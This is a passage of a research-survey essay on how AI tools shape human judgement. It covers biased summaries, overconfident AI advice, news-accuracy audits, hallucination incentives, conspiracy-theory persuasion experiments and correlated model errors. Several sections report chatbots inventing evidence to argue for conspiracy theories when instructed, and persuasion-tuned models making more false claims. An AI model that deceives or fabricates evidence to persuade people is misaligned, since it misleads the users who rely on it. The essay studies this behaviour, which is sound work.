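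Such summaries were rare. The paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks the changes down by direction for four models. About 4% of the product-review summaries were positive when the review was neutral or negative. If each of these raised purchases by 32 points, the average increase across all summaries would be 1.3 points, before subtracting the effect of summaries that erred the other way.

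Summaries that were less favourable than the review were at least as common as more favourable ones. In three of the models, between 6% and 8% of summaries were more favourable and 7% to 8% were less favourable. In the fourth, Phi-3-mini, 11% were more favourable and 24% were less. The most frequent change in all four was from positive to neutral. For most of these models, then, the summaries toned down strong opinions and did not consistently favour the product. Two newer models that the team added later changed the tone of 27% and 28% of the reviews, so the 4% figure may not hold for them.

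Some of the changes may be errors by GPT-4o-mini, another language model, which classified the tone of each text. In a test on 500 reviews, its classification matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. A peer reviewer also objected that the study had no human summarisers for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not say whether people would do better, but replied that nobody could hire people to write summaries on this scale. That is a fair point about what companies can do, but it leaves open whether the models distort more than a hurried human editor, which is the question that divides the mirror and amplifier views.

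People who want to buy a bad radio after reading that it is good are drawing a sensible conclusion from a false report, not adopting a bias. They would presumably change their minds if they read the original. The harm in such cases depends almost entirely on how often the tool is wrong, because readers have no other information.

### Answers that replace "I don't know"

Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro tested whether people still recognise that they don't know an answer when a chatbot offers one. They chose questions that AI models usually get wrong, about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people said "I don't know" 44% of the time without advice and 3% of the time with AI advice. Accuracy fell from 27% to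 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

If accuracy here means the share of all questions that people answered correctly, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Of that increase, 18 percentage points came from questions people would otherwise have answered correctly, and 41 from questions on which they would otherwise have admitted they did not know. Counting only correct answers would miss most of the harm, because people who know they don't know something can look it up.

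Because of how the questions were chosen, these figures show what happens when the tool is wrong, not what happens on average. People who were right 27% of the time alone would have done better by copying any source that was right more often. They could not tell that chatbots are unreliable on film details, because a wrong answer about a uniform reads just like a correct answer about a capital city.

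### Small effects and whether they add up

AI tools' answers about history can be accurate and still influence opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries based on Wikipedia. Others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written either with no political instructions or with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

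| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |

The ordinary GPT-4o summary moved readers about half as far from Wikipedia as the deliberately liberal one did, even though nobody had designed it to persuade. But the evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The difference of 0.1 points was statistically significant across all readers but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect within each group. The deliberately liberal summaries had a significant effect on all three groups.

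Wikipedia is also a debatable baseline. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o made readers more liberal or Wikipedia made them more conservative. It measured opinions about strikes or school curricula, so it also cannot show whether either group ended up closer to the truth. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also gave liberal framings of many similar events, but they tested the effect on readers for only these two events.

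Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but says they could compound for people who often look up facts with chatbots. This is plausible, especially given the drift over six blocks in the face task. If each conversation added 0.1 points and none of the effect wore off, ten conversations would move a reader from moderate to somewhat liberal.

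The face task differs considerably from ordinary chatbot use, though. Participants received a verdict on the question they had just answered, 300 times in one sitting, with no other source to consult. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot about a strike or a protest may see few slanted remarks on any one issue, and can also hear about it from newspapers, colleagues and family.

A chatbot that occasionally makes slanted remarks may therefore be less dangerous than a tool that assesses the same kind of case all day, as one used by a radiologist or recruiter might. This is conjecture, because Shu and colleagues did not test the effects of repeated chatbot use over weeks or months.

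Whether people find out that they were wrong probably also matters. Participants in the face task never saw the right answers. Expert forecasters eventually learn them, and Spiro found no detectable influence of language models on their errors.

### What might protect people

In the face and dot tasks, everybody answered before seeing the tool's answer, and they still learned the bias. Answering first is common advice, and it may stop a person from copying a particular mistake, but it does not protect her next answer from the influence of what she has already seen.

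People who think poorly of an AI tool are only partly protected from its errors. In the hiring experiment, people who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to a considerable extent. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, these people were 45 points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without advice. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, choices changed by only 4 points on average when the AI was severely biased in line with a familiar stereotype, but by 49 points when it was just as biased against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar bias was more obvious. If so, people are least protected against biases that have no counterpart in human prejudice, which are the ones Marin-Llobet and colleagues worry about most.

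Warnings look more promising. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which telling people about the tool's possible errors reduced how much of its bias they took over. Wilson's team also describes an earlier study in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. A general warning is easy to add, but it may also make people ignore a tool when it is right, and it could become less effective after they have dismissed it many times.

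Wilson's team also tried a form of training, in which some participants took the implicit association test before choosing candidates and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first made choices that were about 13 points less stereotyped, but no single comparison between the groups was statistically significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from being reminded of stereotypes, and a much shorter exercise might do that equally well.

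Correcting a tool's errors would spare users the effort, but it can be difficult. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways of making summaries more faithful, and none worked for every model and every problem. When they made one model less likely to use negative words, the share of reviews whose tone changed in the summary fell from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that focused too much on the beginning of the review rose from 7% to 18%.

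### What nobody has measured yet

The largest gap in the evidence is about how long the bias lasts. Glickman and Sharot tested people during or straight after their contact with the tool, and say that this question needs further research. Wilson's experiment took about 25 minutes, and participants in the Yale study gave their opinions as soon as they finished reading. A bias that fades by the next morning would still matter to someone who uses the tool every day, but it would disappear soon after they stopped using it.

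Longer follow-ups are feasible. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested their participants again two months after a chatbot had argued them out of a conspiracy theory, and most of the effect remained. But that conversation changed one explicit belief and gave people reasons they could remember and repeat. A slight bias toward seeing faces as sad has no such reasons to support it, so it might fade sooner, or it might last longer because nobody notices it and argues against it. Glickman and Sharot are particularly concerned about children, whose ideas are easier to change, but all their experiments were with adults.

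The researchers also tested only one round of the loop in their title. They trained a classifier on people's answers, and the classifier changed other people's answers, but they did not train a second classifier on those. The table of labels suggests that a second classifier could be more or less biased than the first. A stronger bias in the answers would tend to increase the classifier's bias, while any gain in people's consistency would reduce it.

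Most of these studies did not involve experienced professionals or real consequences for mistakes. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw the biased scores for real patients and corrected very little of the bias, which suggests that expertise does not guarantee that people will correct a tool's errors. But that study examined which patients entered the programme, and could not show whether working with the scores had changed how doctors judged patients without them. To find out, researchers would have to take the tool away from some regular users and, weeks later, compare their unaided decisions with those of colleagues who had never used it.

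## How often the answers are right, and whether truth has an advantage

People who readily accept a tool's answers will learn from it if the answers are mostly right and pick up its errors if they are not. The corrective view therefore depends on two premises, that chatbots are right more often than the sources they replace and that truth persuades better than falsehood. The evidence for accuracy is mixed but fairly encouraging, while the evidence that truth has a natural advantage is much weaker.

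### Answers about the news

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran the project, and the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

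The 45% includes answers with problems other than factual errors. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Some of these gave no source, and others cited a page that did not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%, and a lack of context affected 14%. Gemini raised the sourcing figure considerably, with sourcing problems in 72% of its answers compared with an average of 18% for the other three. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as a serious source and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

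The questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would ask for this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The journalists were well placed to notice when a chatbot misrepresented their organisation's reporting, but broadcasters have an interest in the result because chatbots compete with them for readers.

Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing. Other difficult questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, have no answer that every grader would accept. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and its share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in this one.

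Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger audit in 2026, in which AI judges graded 12,542 answers from four chatbots to questions about politics, the economy, health and other topics. The company adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The judges found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Because the judges disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, they cannot measure a 9% error rate precisely, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

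Forum AI also says that an answer about the US midterm elections has a 90% chance of being flawed, but it counts partisan lean and citations of foreign state media as flaws, as well as errors. Claude had the best average score for source quality but still made a factual error in four out of ten answers.

A longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If each of a chatbot's answers makes ten claims, and each claim independently has a 96.5% chance of being right, about 30% of the answers will contain at least one error, though only 3.5% of the claims are wrong. A fact-checker rated 99.2% of claims true in the 2024 conspiracy conversations. That figure is a share of claims, so it cannot be compared directly with the 30%, which is a share of answers.

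Many of the errors Forum AI describes look random, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars, but others leaned in one direction. In a comparison of childcare costs, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the United States is. A reader who asked all three might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reaches a milder verdict. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. The chatbots' typical errors were giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

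### Google's summaries

Google often shows an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above its search links. Oumi, a company that makes software for checking AI output, tested these summaries for The New York Times with a public set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions. In early 2026, about 91% of the summaries gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. Roughly half therefore gave the correct answer but included something a reader could not confirm from those sources.

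According to The Decoder, accuracy improved when Google moved the summaries to a newer model, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify rose from 37% to 56%. A company that measured only accuracy would have missed the second change.

Oumi found that 33% of individual claims lacked support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found 11%, based on 98,020 claims in summaries for trending searches. Different methods probably explain part of the gap. Oumi checked each claim only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, while the other study checked claims against the cited pages. Oumi's questions were also deliberately hard, and Google objects that they do not resemble real searches. In the larger study, most of the unsupported claims were simply missing from the cited pages. Such claims may well be true, so neither figure is a rate of false statements.

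A summary can also mislead by omission, even when all its claims are correct. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches, describes an earlier audit in which the vast majority of summaries about baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards. Checking the claims one by one would not reveal what was missing.

### Why models guess

Adam Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation for hallucinations, the false facts that models invent, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A model can learn spelling or grammar from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If a fact appears only once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish it from plausible alternatives and will often produce one of those instead.

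The model could still admit that it does not know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing, much as they reward a program for exaggerating when it labels every blurred kitchen picture "woman".

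Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and taking away points for mistakes. If the required confidence is t and the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should decline. Chatbots seem instead to have become less likely to decline questions about news. They refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first test and 0.5% in the larger test that followed.

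### Chatbots against search results

None of these audits tests whether people would have found better answers elsewhere. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, and chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put these 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to the main search engines.

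The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the story at all, and a first page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search results. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

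Both standards are lenient. A page of search results passes if it has one good link, which the user may never open, and a chatbot can pass even if it raises its doubts too late to help. Meta AI, for example, presented an invented magazine report as real and mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation. The sample of fifteen stories is also small, and Google told NPR that such questions are rare.

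The test was in English only. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, DeepSeek cited Russian state media for the false claim that more than a third of the population had. NewsGuard's earlier English audits were also less favourable, with NewsGuard (2025) reporting that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before. This is hard to compare with NPR's result because the questions and scoring were different.

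The evidence mildly supports the claim that chatbots with web access are at least as accurate as search. This is consistent with the British trials by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people learned about as much from older chatbots as from searching.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If truth had a natural advantage, a chatbot would be better at talking people out of a false belief than into one. Costello and colleagues tested this in 2026 experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 took part, which left similar room for change in both directions. A model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. A fact-checking program classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

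The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, except in one experiment that required accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model argued for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
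| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the small differences between how far people moved towards the theory and how far they moved away from it could be due to chance. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people somewhat further towards the theory than away from it, while Gemini moved them further away. Costello and colleagues therefore conclude that truth had no consistent advantage in how far people moved on average.

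The researchers think the models persuade by supplying many apparent facts, which people cannot check as they talk. In the GPT-4o experiments, a typical conversation lasted five to six minutes and contained about 35 claims. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. The evidence for that preference is weaker than the evidence for the change in belief, because ratings pooled across all four experiments slightly favoured the model that argued against the theory.

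Arguments for the truth did better on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for the theory made many people believe it slightly more, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the experiment with newer models, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by about 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, though both increases could be due to chance. If real posts follow the same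 pattern as these imaginary ones, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less readily than corrections.

Corrections worked well too. After the first experiment, participants learned that the model had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, ending 6 points lower than at the start. This suggests that such beliefs can be undone, but the correction came immediately and from a chatbot with access to the whole conversation. People misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get such a correction.

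### An instruction to be accurate

A simple remedy gave truth a clear advantage, as the third row of the table shows. When the instructions told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its case for the theories lost almost two-thirds of its effect, while its case against them was about as persuasive as before.

Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not promote the theory it was told to promote. This happened in about 15% of the conversations with that instruction, often because the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Where the model did promote the theory, the effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the original. By these figures, the model's failure to follow the instruction explains roughly two-fifths of the reduction and weaker arguments explain the rest, although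 Costello and colleagues attribute most of it to that failure. They also label all the results of this experiment exploratory, because they did not register a separate plan for it.

The remaining effect came largely from true statements. A model can emphasise suspicious details and leave out the context that explains them, much as the chatbot in the earlier example reported only the studies favourable to a supplement. Fact-checkers who look for false sentences will not catch this.

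A developer can also build a similar constraint into the model. GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other newer models, but when told to support a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of the claims it made in favor of a theory were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction in at least 88% of conversations, so users cannot assume that every leading chatbot has such a safeguard.

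### More persuasive and less accurate

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, but large experiments on ordinary political issues point to the same mechanism. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to models about 707 issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not.

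The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in one version of GPT-4o. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier GPT-4o and about 12.5 points less accurate. The researchers also used a second model to pick whichever of at least 12 possible replies it predicted would be most persuasive. For models with public weights, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

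The most persuasive combinations produced an estimated 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore gave people about 15 accurate claims per conversation instead of 5, but also about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

Inaccurate claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional effect on persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies probably arise because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and produces unreliable ones instead.

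Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the models by about 13. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to replies of human length and speed did. This limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

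The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (correlation 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. This is the most direct evidence that audiences will not filter out falsehoods for themselves.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may therefore do less lasting harm, or good, than the immediate results suggest. Some models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so, so replacing people with AI could make what voters hear more or less accurate.

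### Ordinary use and instructions to mislead

A person who asks a chatbot whether aircraft spray mind-control chemicals does not usually tell it to argue for that claim. The experiments on conspiracy theories therefore measure what someone could make a chatbot do, while the audits come closer to measuring the answers people normally get.

In ordinary use, a chatbot can make people more accurate on average even if true claims are no more persuasive than false ones. The standard version of GPT-4o lowered a person's error by 12.9 points when it argued for the right side and raised it by 11.9 when it argued for the wrong one. A chatbot with those effects would reduce error on average if it took the right side more than 48% of the time. If it were right three-quarters of the time, error would fall by an average of 6.7 points. An ordinary answer probably persuades less than a deliberate argument,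 but the 48% threshold stays the same as long as both effects shrink in proportion.

This calculation compares the chatbot with no information at all. A chatbot must meet a higher standard to help a user who would otherwise have searched the web. Chatbots with web access seem to meet that standard for English questions about well-documented falsehoods. AI search summaries as a group did not meet it in NPR's test, and the news audits give little reason to trust any of these tools on details that change from day to day.

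The calculation also assumes that nobody has deliberately chosen the wrong side. A company or campaign can do so through instructions that users never see, and most of the leading models that Costello and colleagues tested would have followed them. An accuracy instruction helps only if whoever writes the instructions wants to include it, so protecting users from deliberate deception depends on developers building models that refuse to deceive, as GPT-5.2 mostly did.

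## Whether errors can become fixed at scale

A pharmacist who gives a wrong answer misleads her own customers, and other pharmacists will mostly make different mistakes. When a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to a million people, their errors don't cancel out. They are all wrong in the same direction on that question, so for them as a group the error works like a bias, even though the chatbot's errors across many questions may go in all directions and look random to someone checking them.

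A small error could last and spread in two ways. Many people may rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Developers may also train new models on the output of old ones, which can pass on the old models' errors.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal times. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety. That analogy alone would suggest that a shared algorithm does well in normal times and fails badly after a shock.

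In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters' errors are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose only one of three applicants is any good. Each recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time, and third 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time, and third 15% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

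| | Competitor uses its recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters. If the shared algorithm ranks her last, neither firm hires her, whereas with separate recruiters the second firm's recruiter can correct the first's mistake.

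The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks her first at least 76% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there. So the theorem shows that better tools can produce worse decisions, but not that they usually do.

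The effect on individual applicants could be larger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random.

But that 20% measures how much the models agree, not how often they are wrong. If all 20 firms had ranked the applicants perfectly for the same job, they would all have interviewed the same 25%, and the other 75% would have got no interviews. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because firms still fill about as many jobs and people with several offers can choose between them. The harm falls on good applicants whom the models misjudge in the same way, and the exclusion rate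 does not show how many there are.

### What a second opinion is worth

A careful user might put the same question to several chatbots. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If n sources have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of each pair have correlation r, then:

squared error of the average = squared error of one source × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Independent sources, with r at 0, would divide the squared error by n. The group is therefore worth:

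number of independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 1, any number of sources is worth one.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already settled events from the prediction site Metaculus. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people. Spiro gives a figure of 1.3 for the models, which is the result for an unlimited number of models with the same correlation.

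Some of the 0.77 correlation comes from the unpredictability of events rather than from shared misconceptions. Two people who forecast 50% for every coin toss will have perfectly correlated errors, because both forecasts miss by the same amount in the same direction each time. Events on Metaculus are also partly unpredictable, so even two excellent forecasters would have correlated errors. The human figure comes from other research, and Spiro did not measure the correlation between individual people on these 568 questions. The gap between models and people may therefore be smaller than it looks.

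In another respect, the correlation understates the problem, because it does not reflect a constant bias. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts does not remove this bias.

### Errors that newer models share

Spiro's models are now old, but newer ones also share many errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 on open-ended mathematics and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions. Small, weak models in the pool probably lowered these averages, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them.

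In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

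Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same kinds of item would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. This comparison favours people, because the answer counted as correct was whichever one most of 100 human judges had chosen.

| Test | Average correlation | Three sources are worth | An unlimited number is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Open-ended mathematics (Chen) | 0.53 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
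| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Multiple-choice science (Chen) | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Human forecasters, as cited by Spiro | 0.20 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The table shows that a third or fourth chatbot adds much less than its users might expect. It does not show that models have become more independent since Spiro's study, because the first row compares errors in probabilities and the next three compare right and wrong answers.

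Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

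### When every model is wrong

The formula describes averages, and it cannot show how often all the sources fail together. Chen proves this in general. For example, three models could each be wrong on half of the questions, with the errors of any two uncorrelated. All three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. Or exactly two might be wrong on each of three-quarters of the questions and none on the rest, so that all three never fail together. Every pair of models has the same error rates and correlation in both cases.

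Failures shared by every model matter most to users, because comparing chatbots cannot reveal them. In Chen's test, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Some of these apparent failures could be due to mistakes in the answer key.

The format of a test also affects how many shared errors it reveals. Chen gave models 79 science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without them. Every model got the same ten questions wrong without options, but there was no question they all got wrong with options. When dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share. People rarely give a chatbot a list of options, so the result without options is probably closer to ordinary use.

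### Whether the models have influenced expert forecasters

Shared errors do more damage if people adopt them. To test whether people do, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open at the time. The forecasts moved towards those of the models, but also towards the truth. After adjusting for the eventual outcome, each 10-point gap between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models, with a plausible range from −0.3 to 0.7.

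The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it would usually have missed a real one. A bigger problem is that the crowd could not have copied the models' forecasts. The "after" forecast was the first one recorded from February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, when GPT-4o and the other models did not exist yet. The result is therefore very weak evidence on whether today's chatbots influence forecasters. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and as a group they were much more accurate than any of the three models.

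Spiro's evidence that the models inherited human errors is suggestive but limited. Across five subject areas, the crowd's average error before ChatGPT correlated at 0.87 with the models' average error. In technology, both overestimated the chance of events by 25 percentage points. With only five areas, a correlation this high could arise by chance about 5% of the time. The technology figure is based on 16 questions, and if unusually few of those events happened, people and models would both look too optimistic even if neither had learned from the other.

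### Models that learn from their own labels

Errors can also persist through training data. Suppose an image-tagging program labels photographs, people post them online with those labels, and the developer collects them to train the next version. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out when such a loop stays stable.

They give the example of pictures of healthcare workers who could be either nurses or doctors. Two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". As with the blurred kitchen pictures, a program that always picks the more likely answer will label every new picture "nurse". If the new pictures double the size of the collection, 83% of it will then be labeled "nurse", compared with 67% if the program assigns labels at random in the existing proportions.

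Most programs fall somewhere in between. Say a program's output is always δ points more skewed than its training data, and each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the program. The skew stops growing once the new examples are, on average, as skewed as the existing ones. If the data are then b points more skewed than people's labels:

b = k × (b + δ) / (m + k), so b = k × δ / m

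The program's own output is δ points more skewed than that:

total skew added = b + δ = δ × (m + k) / m

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total cannot exceed this amount, provided that δ does not grow. If the program adds 1 point and labels half of the new examples, the total is at most 2 points. If it labels 80% of them, the total is at most 5. If humans label none of them, there is no limit. The limit therefore depends on how much the program exaggerates in a single round and what share of the new labels comes from humans.

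They tested the result in three settings. In a set of animal and vehicle pictures, half of which showed dogs, the share that the program labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even when the program supplied 80% of the new labels. Its accuracy improved as the collection grew. The second setting used the photographs in which Zhao's team had found exaggerated gender differences. For activities with more women than men, women were 70% of the people in the data, about 90% in the first program's predictions, and 97% after 16 rounds. The share of men also rose in activities with more men than women.

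In the third setting, a small language model completed sentences. When it picked words at random from the more probable ones, its output changed little over the rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks in its sentences rose from 2.5 to 5.7, and its toxic output fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. The first version was already less toxic than its data, and the loop exaggerated this difference too.

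Chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, which should help keep them stable. But people choose which answers to post online and may prefer striking or agreeable ones. Taori and Hashimoto did not include this selection in their experiments, so their bound may not hold for real chatbots.

### How rare content disappears

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeated training on model output makes rare content disappear, an effect known as model collapse. In the simplest version of this training, each model learns only from the previous model's output.

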